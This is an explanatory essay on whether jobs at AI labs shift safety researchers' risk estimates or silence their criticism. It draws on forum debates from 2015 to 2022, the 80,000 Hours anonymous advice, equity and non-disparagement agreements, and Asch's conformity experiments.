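# Whether working at an AI lab changes safety researchers' risk views and quiets their criticism

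## AI labs, their safety staff, and two distinct worries

AI labs are organisations, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that build advanced general-purpose AI. Their safety researchers work to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. From 2015 to 2022, people who feared a catastrophe from AI argued over whether taking these jobs would lead researchers to see less danger, or to say less about it in public. The answer affects how far outsiders should trust what lab staff tell them, and whether someone worried about AI should take such a job.

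Capabilities work is research or engineering that makes AI systems more capable. A person's risk view is their estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how hard that is to prevent.

### The labs from 2015 to 2022

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was the oldest of the three. It had a team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and in August 2022 a post on the web forum LessWrong, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), set out that team's views on the case for expecting disaster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system that could do most of the work humans do.)

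OpenAI started as a non-profit, and its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That changed in March 2019, when Sam Altman announced a separate for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that would seek outside capital, as Fortune (2019) reported. Microsoft invested that July. OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit" and said one of its purposes was to "attract employees with startup-like equity". Vice reported that the cap allowed first-round investors to earn up to 100 times what they put in, with employees' returns "negotiated in advance". Researchers who joined in 2016 drew a salary from a non-profit, but by 2020 new hires could also hold a stake in a company's commercial success.

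Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, and it presented itself as a safety organisation from the outset. It called itself "an AI safety and research company" when it announced its first $124 million of funding (Anthropic, 2021). It still had only around 40 staff, by its own count, when it raised a further $580 million.

People and organisations worried about AI have given several reasons for helping to build it. OpenAI argued in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI changed society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wanted to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances capabilities, and published the 11 replies as *Anonymous advice*. Expert 8 argued that one more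 worried person speeds up the field very little (around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021), but might come to shape norms inside a lab. On this view, safety researchers help more by influencing colleagues and organisations than through their research. Expert 10 thought of employees as part of an organisation's "conscience", and Expert 1 recommended labs as places to learn skills.

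Most of these reasons assume that worried employees will stay worried and willing to speak up, at least internally, since they can influence a lab toward caution only while both are true. If the job wears away either the worry or the willingness, the case for taking it is much weaker.

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022), Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, estimated that the company had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and that researchers made up around half the organisation. So about one researcher in five worked on alignment, and about one employee in ten. Hilton called the categories loose, since people on different teams often worked together. He also had the strong impression, without survey data to support it, that only a minority of staff would name existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something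 comparably permanent) as their top reason for joining. He thought more of those who came for safety-focused roles would cite it as a substantial motive.

### Changed belief and suppressed speech

People often worry that working at an AI lab "corrupts" or "captures" safety researchers. This worry combines two claims, that employment changes what researchers believe and that it changes what they say. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he distinguished the danger that a lab job would restrict or distort what he could tell the public from the danger that it would "distort your views directly".

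Working at a lab could change a researcher's risk views or quiet her criticism, and either can happen without the other. As an example of the first alone, suppose Ruth joins a lab believing that advanced AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Her contract doesn't limit what she may say about the lab, and no manager ever asks to see a draft. She eats lunch every day with people who find the fear old-fashioned. After three years she puts the chance at 5 per cent, although she can't name an argument or a result that would have persuaded her when she started. She often shares her new estimate with the public, and she means it.

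Piotr joins with the same estimate and still holds it three years later. He repeats it to his sister and to a few colleagues he trusts. But he has signed an agreement not to criticise the lab, and he turns down every journalist who calls, so the public never hears his estimate.

Ruth and Piotr both used to publish warnings about the lab's work, and both have stopped. A count of critical public statements would fall for both of them, but would not show why. An anonymous survey of risk views would show the change in Ruth's views and nothing unusual about Piotr's. Releasing Piotr from his agreement would bring his criticism back within days, but a similar release would not lead Ruth to speak out, because she no longer has any criticism to voice.

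The two can also reinforce each other. If people like Piotr keep quiet inside the lab as well as outside it, new recruits hear fewer worries from experienced staff and may conclude that those staff have none.

### What counts as co-option

Co-option is a change in someone's beliefs or public speech that favours their employer and results from the job rather than from better evidence. Ruth and Piotr are both examples. The condition about evidence is the most important part of the definition, because people also learn things by working at a lab.

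If Ruth had instead spent her three years testing unreleased models, and a method for supervising them had kept working at sizes where she had expected it to fail, her estimate might also have dropped from 30 to 5 per cent. The job would be a cause of the change because it gave her access to the results, but she would have learned from the results themselves. A rough test for learning is whether a careful person outside the lab, starting from Ruth's old estimate, would move about as far as she did after seeing the same results. If that person would barely move, something else about the job has influenced her. In practice the answer may well be a mixture, with evidence accounting for part of a shift and the lunches for the rest.

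Carlsmith had this distinction in mind when he declined to promise that his opinions would not change. He planned to keep in touch with people of varied views, but he did not want to commit to "learning nothing" that would bring him closer to his new colleagues' views, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. If co-option included every move toward the employer's position, any such learning would count as co-option.

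The definition doesn't require bad faith. Carlsmith mentions that he might write less publicly partly because people at a lab are busy. If a researcher has no time to write up criticisms, the job has quieted them and the employer benefits, even if nobody at the lab wanted that. The definition excludes changes in the other direction. Hilton, for example, reported that some OpenAI employees had become motivated by existential risk since joining the company.

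Outsiders have trouble telling co-option from learning because in both cases the researcher says "I know more now, and I am less worried". The evidence that would settle the question may be confidential. It may also be a skewed sample if reassuring results spread within a lab more easily than alarming ones, so that a researcher reasons well from what he or she has seen and still ends up too confident. Asking the researcher may not help, because of motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one has an interest in reaching. People who do this examine unwelcome arguments closely and accept welcome ones with little scrutiny, and it feels to them like ordinary thinking.

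Hilton's own post shows how little an outsider can infer about whether a job has shaped someone's views. He wrote it as an employee, and Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft, but he stated that the views were his own. In a March 2026 note, he wrote that he no longer held many of the opinions in it and warned that OpenAI's leadership tended to make misleading statements. He also wrote that many of the post's claims no longer held true of OpenAI, which suggests that the company had changed. His position in 2022 may have coloured his judgement, and he may also have learned more since then.

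A related idea is value drift, a gradual change in someone's goals or convictions that they would not have endorsed beforehand. It can also happen to people without an employer, such as a monk or a student. Expert 4 in the 80,000 Hours collection described how it could happen at an AI lab. Someone goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to gain skills, makes friends among AI researchers, comes to appreciate the systems, and ends up agreeing that the risk is "overblown", without ever hearing an argument for that conclusion that they would have accepted at the start. Ruth's case follows the same pattern.

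Lab staff can also differ from outside critics through selection, meaning who joins and who leaves. Suppose 100 people are qualified for safety jobs, and 50 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent while the other 50 put it at 10 per cent, for an average of 25 per cent. If all 50 of the less worried accept an offer from a lab and only 10 of the more worried do, the average inside the lab is 15 per cent on the first day, compared with 40 per cent among the 40 people who stayed away. A survey would find a wide gap between insiders and outsiders even though no one had changed their mind. Expert 1 wrote that people at labs focused on capabilities tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity explained a significant part of this. The phrase "have or develop" covers both views people held before joining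 and views they formed afterward, so the remark leaves open how much of the pattern employment produced.

### Four proposed routes

People who think lab employment co-opts safety researchers have proposed four main ways it happens: through colleagues, money, contracts, and the employer's control over public statements. Each would leave different evidence.

Colleagues mainly influence what researchers believe. People take their sense of what is reasonable from those around them, which is why Carlsmith worried that labs could be echo chambers. If colleagues do have this effect, researchers' risk views should move toward the local average the longer they stay in the job, and the change should appear in private conversation and anonymous surveys as much as in public. It should be weaker in people who keep close friends outside the lab. It should also depend on the team, so a newcomer who sits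 among very worried colleagues should become more worried.

Money can bias what researchers believe, through motivated reasoning, and what they say, through fear of losing it. Much of this money is equity that vests, meaning that employees come to own it over a period of service, for instance a quarter of the shares after each of four years. Those who leave early normally give up the rest. If money has these effects, people with more at stake relative to their other wealth should be more optimistic and less critical, and somewhat less so once they have sold their shares. OpenAI staff should also have been franker before 2019, when they had no equity to hold, though much else about the company changed in the same years. Carlsmith says that investments in AI companies generally create a similar, less direct incentive. If he is right, a critic outside the labs who owns AI stocks should show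 some of the same bias.

Contracts can restrict what safety staff say about a lab. A non-disclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, but the signer can still criticise the lab using public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the other party, even with true and public information. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing employees contained both kinds of provision, barred criticism for life, and put already vested equity at risk. If contracts are what quiets people, their private views of risk should stay the same, while their public criticism should stop when they sign and resume when they are released. People under a non-disparagement agreement should also keep talking about the dangers of AI in general but avoid discussing the company they know best. Such an agreement makes silence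 hard to interpret, as a commenter under Hilton's post complained, because when well-informed people may not criticise a lab, their silence is weaker evidence that there is nothing to criticise.

Employer control of statements includes formal approval of drafts and employees' informal knowledge that a manager will read what they publish. It too affects what people say, but only while they are employed. If it is keeping staff quiet, they should become noticeably blunter soon after they leave. That change should be smaller or absent when a non-disparagement agreement still binds them, so an outsider cannot conclude that quiet former employees were content when they worked there.

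If safety researchers change their risk views because they have better information, the changes should follow particular results, and outsiders should change their views similarly once the lab publishes those results. Some of the changes should also be toward greater alarm, since there is no reason to expect everything researchers learn inside a lab to be good news.

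## How the worry was voiced from 2015 to 2022

OpenAI's first public critics objected to the harm its research might do and said little about how working there might affect its employees. That worry emerged later and piecemeal, mostly in comment threads on blogs and forums. The people who raised it often didn't distinguish between what lab staff believed, what they said in public, and what they helped build.

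### Objections to OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander responded to OpenAI's launch that December and argued against its plan to share its results with everyone. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI system until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr Amoral has less to do, so he wins any fair race. Dr Good can win only with a head start, which he gets if the best researchers understand the danger and join his team. Publishing removes that head start, because Dr Amoral can download the half-tested design and run it.

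Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because openness would then keep any one company from gaining too much power. He thought openness was far too risky if AI might go from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in about a month, and if a powerful system might resist correction.

The essay is about OpenAI's backers, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and does not discuss what employees believe or what they may say. Alexander thought the backers were well informed about the danger, and he couldn't see why such people would back OpenAI. He hoped they knew something he didn't, but people in the field had given him the impression that careless teams were advancing too fast for a careful one to keep up. If so, OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who were as frightened as ever. He also declined to question the decisions of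 people "smarter and better informed" than himself. An outsider who defers in this way can't act as a check on insiders, and if lab jobs did make staff too optimistic, the outsider would adopt their optimism.

In April 2017 Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was relevant to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If the research was relevant, OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor and made both companies more likely to skimp on safety. If it wasn't, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was drawing money and talent away from organisations working on the real problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Several commenters rejected the premise of a two-company race, since Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were also doing advanced research. One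 commenter thought that DeepMind's victory over a Go champion had done much more than OpenAI to spur competition in Asia.

Unlike Alexander, Hoffman wrote about employees. He named Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and John Schulman, and called Christiano, a former housemate, one of the most careful safety thinkers he knew. He said many people at OpenAI seemed genuinely concerned about safety and had done real work on it. So his charge was only that the organisation did harm, and it puzzled him that good people had produced this result.

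The silence he noticed was among people outside the company. When he talked to people in the AI risk community, many tried to make the best case for OpenAI, but none would say they personally thought OpenAI, as first conceived, was a good idea. In the comments, he added that something was going badly wrong if a company could promise to do things that experts considered harmful and attract so few public complaints.

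One commenter replied that safety-minded people who had gone to work at OpenAI had already changed it, leaving it "Open" in name only. Another pointed out that two of its senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had said publicly that they would not release dangerous work. Hoffman thought such "winks by insiders" counted for less than institutional incentives and public coordination, and he suggested distrusting all of OpenAI's specific promises because they contradicted one another. Both sides agreed about what the staff believed but disagreed about whether those beliefs would affect what the company did.

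Sarah Constantin, in a comment under the same post, came closest to making a claim about changed beliefs. She thought that making a very powerful AI safe would take entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science, so the work would not fit neatly into a machine-learning career. But people, she argued, prefer to believe that they can solve the most important problems without giving up professional success, which gives them an incentive to think that safety is fairly easy and that existing machine-learning tools will be enough. She called the idea "dangerously seductive".

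This is an argument about motivated reasoning, but Constantin did not claim that anyone at OpenAI had changed their mind after joining. The incentive she described would affect anyone who wanted a career in machine learning, including students who had never worked in a lab. By her account, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, already favoured a modest technical approach to safety in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed. Christiano, whom she also criticised, replied that he gave his approach about even odds of working, and that MIRI's researchers thought it impossible rather than too easy. Zvi Mowshowitz answered that the approach was both far easier than MIRI's and unlikely to work. If so, the incentive Constantin described could still lead researchers to choose that approach because it suits their careers, even if they are honest about its odds.

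### Open Philanthropy's grant

Hoffman wrote shortly after Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant so far, $30 million to OpenAI. By his account, this was more than its recent grants to MIRI and three other AI safety organisations combined. Open Philanthropy made the grant to gain influence, not because it thought OpenAI was short of money. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky.

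Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties in its published explanation of the grant. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Constantin, commenting under Hoffman's post, said that from the outside this looked like nepotism. The explanation relied on "technical advisors" for the judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the major players, and included no survey of the other organisations working on AI safety. In her view a friend could reasonably get someone a job interview, but an impersonal test should decide who got the job, and she could not find one here. She also thought that a funder who gives money to gain influence can't easily show the public what it has achieved, because the influence happens in private.

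A blogger who wrote as Aceso Under Glass defended the grant, arguing that OpenAI's main rivals were companies or government bodies that couldn't accept donations, and that Open Philanthropy had never presented its grants as prizes in a fair contest. The blogger was a friend of Amodei's, and admitted knowing confidential things through him and having "outsourced" any opinion on AI risk to him since before he joined OpenAI. Hoffman said that the nepotism would not have bothered him by itself, since the much smaller grant to MIRI involved just as many conflicts of interest. He was more worried about a strategy of giving large sums to whoever already had the most money in order to influence them.

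The suspicion in this exchange was that friendship had coloured a funder's judgement, and nobody accused an employee of being co-opted. The exchange still complicates any comparison between lab staff and outsiders, which depends on the outsiders having formed their views independently. In 2017 one of the most influential outsiders lived with two of the insiders, and at least one person who defended the grant had taken their view of the risk from an OpenAI researcher.

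### The 2020 LessWrong question

In August 2020, six months after the journalist Karen Hao reported on secrecy inside OpenAI, a LessWrong user asked whether the company's work would unintentionally increase existential risk. Vaniver, a user who had worked at MIRI, replied that the people who know most about OpenAI are closest to it and therefore more careful about what they say. This claim is about what people say, and it could be true even if no one had signed an agreement or been forbidden to speak, since people may hold back out of loyalty to friends or because they want to keep hearing the news. It also implies that most answers on an open forum will come from people who know less.

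Vaniver also claimed that many machine-learning researchers concentrate on technical problems and pick up their "political" opinions socially. Their view on whether the benefits of AI should be spread widely or concentrated, for example, may depend mostly on who they have lunch with. This is very close to Ruth's case, but Vaniver was describing researchers with no settled view on a question outside their work. A safety researcher who has thought about catastrophic risk for years and joined a lab because of it may be much harder to sway. The influence could also run the other way, with a worried newcomer persuading colleagues. Vaniver did not know how the factors added up, but concluded that people who take safety seriously should consider working at OpenAI, especially on its safety teams.

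In the same answer, Vaniver insisted that the question needed a comparison. Asking whether MIRI reduces risk, for example, could mean comparing the present world with one in which its staff had vanished, one in which it had closed and they had found other jobs, or one in which another organisation had absorbed it. A claim that a lab job changed someone's beliefs likewise needs a comparison with the beliefs that person would have held after the same years spent elsewhere, and none of the critics from these years had one.

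### Corporate influence on AI ethics research

Researchers who studied discrimination, surveillance and other present-day harms of AI had their own argument about corporate influence. It was mostly about academics who took company money, and only partly about employees.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally binding regulation, and that they supported academics whose work pointed toward voluntary principles. The charge concerned the direction of a whole field. Funding could change that direction without altering any academic's views, because companies could choose among people who already disagreed and make those who sincerely believed in voluntary principles more prominent.

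Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for academic research for decades while the evidence against smoking grew. They examined computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and found that more than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. That count measures how common the funding was, but it can't establish whether the funding changed what anyone thought or wrote. Testing that would require comparing funded and unfunded researchers, or the same researchers before and after funding, and accounting for differences in who receives funding.

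In 2021, the year after Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, former Google employee Meredith Whittaker argued that modern AI research needs computing power and data that only a few companies have in quantity, so even academics who are not on those companies' payrolls depend on them. The companies can therefore shape which questions people study, and critics risk losing access or support. This is closer to an allegation of suppressed speech than either of the others. If Whittaker is right, researchers who leave a lab for a university may still depend on the industry.

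The people who feared catastrophe from AI seldom argued in these terms. When they mentioned money at all, they mostly worried about where it went. They did encounter the tobacco comparison in 2022, when someone used it against an individual employee.

### Whether to shun capabilities researchers

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. In 2022 the user Agrippa complained on the movement's online forum about constantly meeting capabilities researchers and AI salespeople in the community. Agrippa thought that most members considered such work about the worst thing a person could do, but that everyone treated the people who did it like anyone else. Agrippa argued for ostracising them and compared them to lobbyists for the nuclear arms industry.

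The complaint was about harm and motive. Agrippa saw little evidence that these researchers cared about anything except "mild fun and status incentives", in which case they had no concern for the job to weaken. One reply came closer to the question of changed convictions. It defended capabilities jobs as training, arguing that someone who spent half a career on capabilities and half on safety would probably do much more good than someone who never worked on AI. A sceptic asked how many people with this plan ever moved to safety, and doubted that most did, but had no figures. Even a low number would be hard to interpret. Some might stay in capabilities because they had come to see less danger, as in the shift that Expert 4 described to 80,000 Hours, while others might like the salary or be unable to get a safety job.

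Other replies defended the labs' worried employees more directly. One person called ostracism "a huge error", arguing that less cautious people would take these jobs if effective altruists refused them, and that safety-conscious staff had already set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Agrippa agreed that having people on the inside seemed useful, but found it hard to imagine what a worried researcher could have done within the Manhattan Project to lower the risk of nuclear war. Someone else said that capabilities researchers greatly outnumbered safety researchers, and warned that shunning the capabilities researchers might turn them against alignment work.

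Agrippa answered that people care about their standing among friends, whatever the numbers in the wider world. Agrippa had become vegan partly because admired people in the community were vegan, and expected social pressure to influence AI careers too. Like the fear about lab lunches, this argument assumes that people take their convictions from those around them. If so, disapproval from friends outside a lab might offset some of the influence of colleagues inside it.

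But the friends were not voicing much disapproval. The critics were also holding back, although no lab employed them. Agrippa guessed that at least 20 per cent of the community thought ordinary capabilities work was terrible, and was surprised that no open argument had followed. Agrippa felt unable even to begin the conversation without breaking the community's norm of charitable interpretation. Another participant was comfortable criticising large organisations in public, but would have been less comfortable criticising individual researchers, and preferred to persuade them privately.

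One participant proposed a remedy that would have applied to value drift. This person ran a cryptocurrency venture group whose members had committed in advance to give everything they earned beyond $2 million after tax to effective altruist causes. People who took capabilities jobs to work on safety later could make similarly specific commitments before they started, and others would trust their intentions only if they did. The pledge would record what a person wanted before the job could change it. The proposer admitted that it's harder to write a pledge for a career than for a sum of money. A strict promise could also hold people to a plan they had good reasons to drop.

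Another participant preferred charity to ostracism, arguing that capabilities work might be among the most harmful jobs but was also among the best ways to gain skills. Four years later, this participant told Agrippa that Agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position". The participant now thought that a better response than either would have been to ask whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research before deciding whom to shun. If the line is unclear, outsiders can't infer much about researchers' convictions from their projects.

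### The dispute under Hilton's post

Hilton's August 2022 post sorted common impressions of OpenAI into accurate ones and misconceptions. A commenter replied with a parody in the same format, written as though on behalf of someone at the tobacco company Philip Morris International. The parody listed as "accurate impressions" that the company was the world's largest producer of cigarettes and that most of its employees worked on making tobacco products and marketing them in the developing world. The joke was that an employee can describe a harmful company calmly and even accurately while still making it look better than it deserves.

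Hilton replied that the two cases differed in important ways, and that such rhetoric was an excellent way to discourage OpenAI employees from ever engaging with the alignment community. If he was right, some staff may stay silent because outsiders mock them when they speak, even without pressure from their employer. An outsider who saw only the silence could easily blame the lab.

Some readers thought the parody went too far but had a point. One expected Philip Morris to be more deliberately deceptive than Hilton, but still found that Hilton's post had an effect much like "safetywashing", making a company appear more concerned with safety than it is. This reader thought practically nobody held three of the five misconceptions Hilton listed. The post corrected weak versions of the criticism, which gave the impression of answering critics without addressing what they actually said. This complaint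 is about what an employee said in public, and it would apply even if Hilton hadn't changed his mind or held anything back.

Apart from a complaint about non-disparagement agreements, the thread's clearest statement about silence came from Adam Scholl, who remarked that people outside OpenAI had long criticized the company more harshly in private than in public. This fits what Hoffman had noticed in 2017, when he couldn't find anyone to defend OpenAI's founding as their own view, yet saw few public complaints. If outsiders with no contract or equity toned down their public criticism for years, some of the restraint among lab staff probably has the same causes, such as friendship or a wish to stay on good terms with people they hoped to influence. It would therefore be useful to compare the restraint of staff with that of similar outsiders, but nobody in these threads had measured either.

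### Safety staff who "sell out"

The argument soon moved from capabilities researchers to safety researchers. Some time after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the forum post *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asked effective altruists to stop judging one another for working on safety at large labs. Its author had overheard someone at a San Francisco Bay Area party teasing a friend for taking such a job, on the grounds that anyone working at a company advancing AI was raising the risk. The author thought that strangers couldn't know a person's reasons for taking a job, that people respond badly to unsolicited advice, and that nobody yet knew which organisation's plan would work.

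"Selling out" suggests giving up one's principles for money, but the overheard joke was based on the harm the company did, and would apply equally to an employee who had kept their principles. Few of the replies claimed that lab jobs changed people. One commenter reported meeting a capabilities developer at Anthropic who put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent but didn't seem to have thought much about safety. This is a single second-hand story, but it shows that someone can give a high risk estimate and still work on capabilities, so a survey that asked only for the estimate would miss part of what critics were worried about.

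The author added in the replies that people doing safety work at a lab had probably already weighed the obvious objections to working there. One commenter doubted this and distrusted the job titles. The commenter argued that a lab could call a role "AI safety" and assign work whose main result was more revenue, such as setting up the training methods that make a model follow instructions. The lab could then hire worried and talented people who would otherwise have stayed away, and it would benefit even if they never changed their beliefs or censored themselves. The commenter also thought that calling capabilities work "safety" was becoming more common and making it harder for people in the field to coordinate.

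The most developed objection was that shielding people from criticism keeps them from learning things they need to know. The commenter argued that effective altruists who had suspected FTX of wrongdoing should have confronted people who worked there, and that a rule against criticising individuals would have prevented this. The commenter applied the same reasoning to AI labs, arguing that employees who act in good faith need to know that informed people think their work is harmful, and that their response to the argument helps others judge whether to trust them. Under a norm of politeness, a researcher who joins a lab will mostly hear about the risks from colleagues, which strengthens any influence they have.

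## Colleagues and workplace culture

A safety researcher who joins an AI lab will spend more time with its staff than with almost anyone else. Ordinary office life might be enough to change what she believes, without anyone putting pressure on her. Ruth's case shows how this could happen. She put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent when she joined and at 5 per cent three years later.

### How a job could change a risk view

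In her first months at the lab, Ruth makes friends with clever, kind colleagues, most of whom don't worry much about AI. She may once have assumed that unworried people hadn't thought about the question. Now she knows several who have, and she treats their calm as evidence that the risk is low. This is reasonable up to a point, because informed opinions are evidence, but it is easy to count the same opinion more than once. If five colleagues each tell her the risk is about 5 per cent, and four of them took the figure from the fifth, she has heard only one independent estimate.

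Her colleagues also give her arguments, and a lopsided mix can mislead her even if each argument is sound. Suppose every worrying argument she hears multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 1.25, and every reassuring one divides them by 1.25. Her 30 per cent equals odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. In a year at the lab she hears eight reassuring arguments and two worrying ones, all new to her. The two worrying arguments cancel two of the reassuring ones, and dividing 0.43 by 1.25 for each of the remaining six gives 0.11, or a probability of about 10 per cent. If she had spent the year among very worried people and heard the opposite mix, she would have ended up at about 62 per cent. In both cases she weighs each argument correctly but wrongly treats the ten she heard as a fair sample of all the arguments there are.

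Pride in the work could also make researchers less worried about risk. A researcher might join a lab because she fears AI, mainly the more capable systems still to come, and then spend months getting a current model to behave. After learning its quirks and fixing many of its faults, she may find it hard to picture the model as a threat. Her view is partly based on knowledge, since she knows better than most people what the model can't do. But working with this model teaches her much less about the later systems she feared.

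It is also uncomfortable to think your own job is harmful. People feel tension, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Ruth thinks of herself as a decent person, believes AI could kill everyone, and works for a company that builds it. She could end the tension by giving up her job and many of her friendships. She could also lower her estimate of the risk, or keep it and change a related belief, for example by deciding that her lab is more careful than its rivals or that someone else would build the same systems anyway. Those beliefs may be true, but if she adopts them because they are comfortable, a survey that measured only her risk estimate would not show the change.

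A safety researcher who joins a lab also sees less of the people who used to worry with her. This can happen without a quarrel, because she is busy and her new friends work nearby. She then has fewer conversations in which someone might challenge a bad argument. This is a problem for people who, like Agrippa, wanted the community to shun those in capabilities jobs. The threat of disapproval might deter some people from taking such jobs, but those who took one anyway would have only their colleagues left to talk to.

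These influences would act at different speeds. The discomfort can start as soon as Ruth accepts the offer, so colleagues can't explain a change of mind that happens before her first day. Friendships and one-sided arguments take months to have an effect. To tell these influences apart, someone would have to interview the same people privately several times, starting before they had an offer.

### What the 80,000 Hours respondents said

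The best-known warnings about the influence of colleagues come from anonymous advice that 80,000 Hours collected from 11 of the 22 people it approached. The page is undated, but *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022) lists the piece among that week's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. It had ten replies then, so the eleventh came later. By the summary's count, two were mostly in favour of taking roles that advance capabilities, four said it depends, three were mostly against and one was strongly against.

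80,000 Hours chose people it considered well informed and knew to disagree, and it thought the replies probably covered the range of opinion in the larger group. Because the sample was picked for variety and half of it is missing, the count can't show how common each opinion was. 80,000 Hours asked about the good and harm that such roles do, not whether working at a lab changes people, and most respondents didn't bring that up.

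Most of the experts considered the work itself. Expert 2 thought some safety research unavoidably overlapped with capabilities work. Expert 6 wanted people to ask how a project would affect when AGI arrived, other companies' spending and alignment research, and advised caution about anything that removed a bottleneck. Expert 7, in a single sentence, recommended scepticism by default. Expert 11 thought the most important thing was whether the first two to five major labs could deal with each other and the public in good faith, and that noticeably improving those relations could justify an employee's capabilities job. Expert 3 accepted that worried employees might influence the culture among capabilities researchers, but thought the harm of bringing AGI closer completely outweighed this. Expert 3 added that conscientious people could also influence the culture by refusing such jobs.

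Two of the sterner replies warned people against deceiving themselves when choosing a job. Expert 5 told readers not to fall for "paper-thin excuses" about a project's relevance to alignment. Expert 9 objected to people who justified speeding up capabilities by citing the need for more advanced models or the hope that a friendly company would reach AGI first.

Only Experts 1 and 4 discussed beliefs changing on the job. Expert 1 had noticed that staff at capabilities labs tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and told readers to "always assume that you are psychologically affected by the environment you work in". Expert 1 recommended moving between workplaces, and would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spent some time at labs and some time at a safety-only organisation such as ARC or Redwood, in an academic group, or working independently, since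 both labs and other settings offer an important perspective. Expert 1 also warned about people who stay in a comfortable capabilities role, keep getting promoted and never quite start on the central safety problems. This could happen even to someone whose view of the risk hadn't changed.

Expert 4 described how a person can come to dismiss the risk without meeting an argument they would once have accepted. Expert 4 leaned towards taking a capabilities job to learn skills if the person kept socialising with people who worry about AI and kept reading new work on the risk, and leaned against it otherwise. For people who wanted to lobby for safety from inside, Expert 4 favoured very senior roles and advised against junior ones.

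Expert 4 told a hypothetical story and said it would not be surprising, but gave no actual case. The advice appears in the weekly summary as "Value drift is common", a stronger claim than Expert 4 made. Expert 1 wrote from experience, but gave no names or numbers and could only guess at the causes.

Expert 10 didn't discuss changed beliefs directly but gave the most practical advice for an employee who wants to keep her own judgement. The expert said she should watch what the company does, ask colleagues to explain the reasons, and speak up when she is unhappy. She should spend at least 95 per cent of her working time doing her job well, because people take criticism more seriously from a high performer. She should also avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to move to a job more purely devoted to doing good, and keep asking herself whether she could still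 move. Being able to leave gives her less reason to persuade herself that staying is right.

In a 40-hour week the remaining 5 per cent comes to two hours, and Ruth's lunches take longer than that. Expert 4's precautions have a different weakness. A person who gradually loses her worry also loses her reason to read worried authors, and may come to find them naive, so she is likely to drop the habit just when she needs it. If she had instead promised a friend outside the lab a long talk every month, the habit would probably last longer, because the friend would notice when she stopped calling.

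80,000 Hours used the replies when writing its career review of these jobs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company*. The review lists, among other drawbacks, that social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risks. It generally advises that some of these roles may be a reader's best option and others may be extremely harmful, and that anyone who takes one should be willing to leave if they conclude that the work does harm.

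Paul Christiano made a similar observation to Expert 1's in August 2022, two months before the survey appeared. He had already left OpenAI when he commented that some arguments common there probably owed a lot to motivated cognition (another name for motivated reasoning) or to selection. He had worked with the people he was describing, so his impression is worth more than an outsider's. But his remark, like Expert 1's, doesn't show how much the job itself caused the pattern. Because the survey was anonymous, readers also can't tell whether Expert 1 reached the same opinion independently of Christiano.

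### Experiments on conformity and self-persuasion

Experiments can separate influence from selection, because the experimenter decides who is exposed to what. The best-known experiments on conformity are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s. Asch sat each of 123 male students in a group and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The other members were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with the group on about 37 per cent of those rounds, although people judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group.

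Some differences between an AI lab and Asch's experiment would make people more likely to adopt the group's view, and others less likely. Asch's students could see which line was right, but nobody can look up the chance of an AI catastrophe, and people rely on others more when the answer is unclear. Ruth's colleagues also mean what they say, and she is with them for years. But she had thought about the question for a long time before she met them, while Asch's students had a few seconds with each set of lines. Asch also measured what people said in front of a group. Far fewer followed the majority when they could write their answers down privately, so many of those who gave in had kept their own opinion, which makes them more like Piotr than Ruth.

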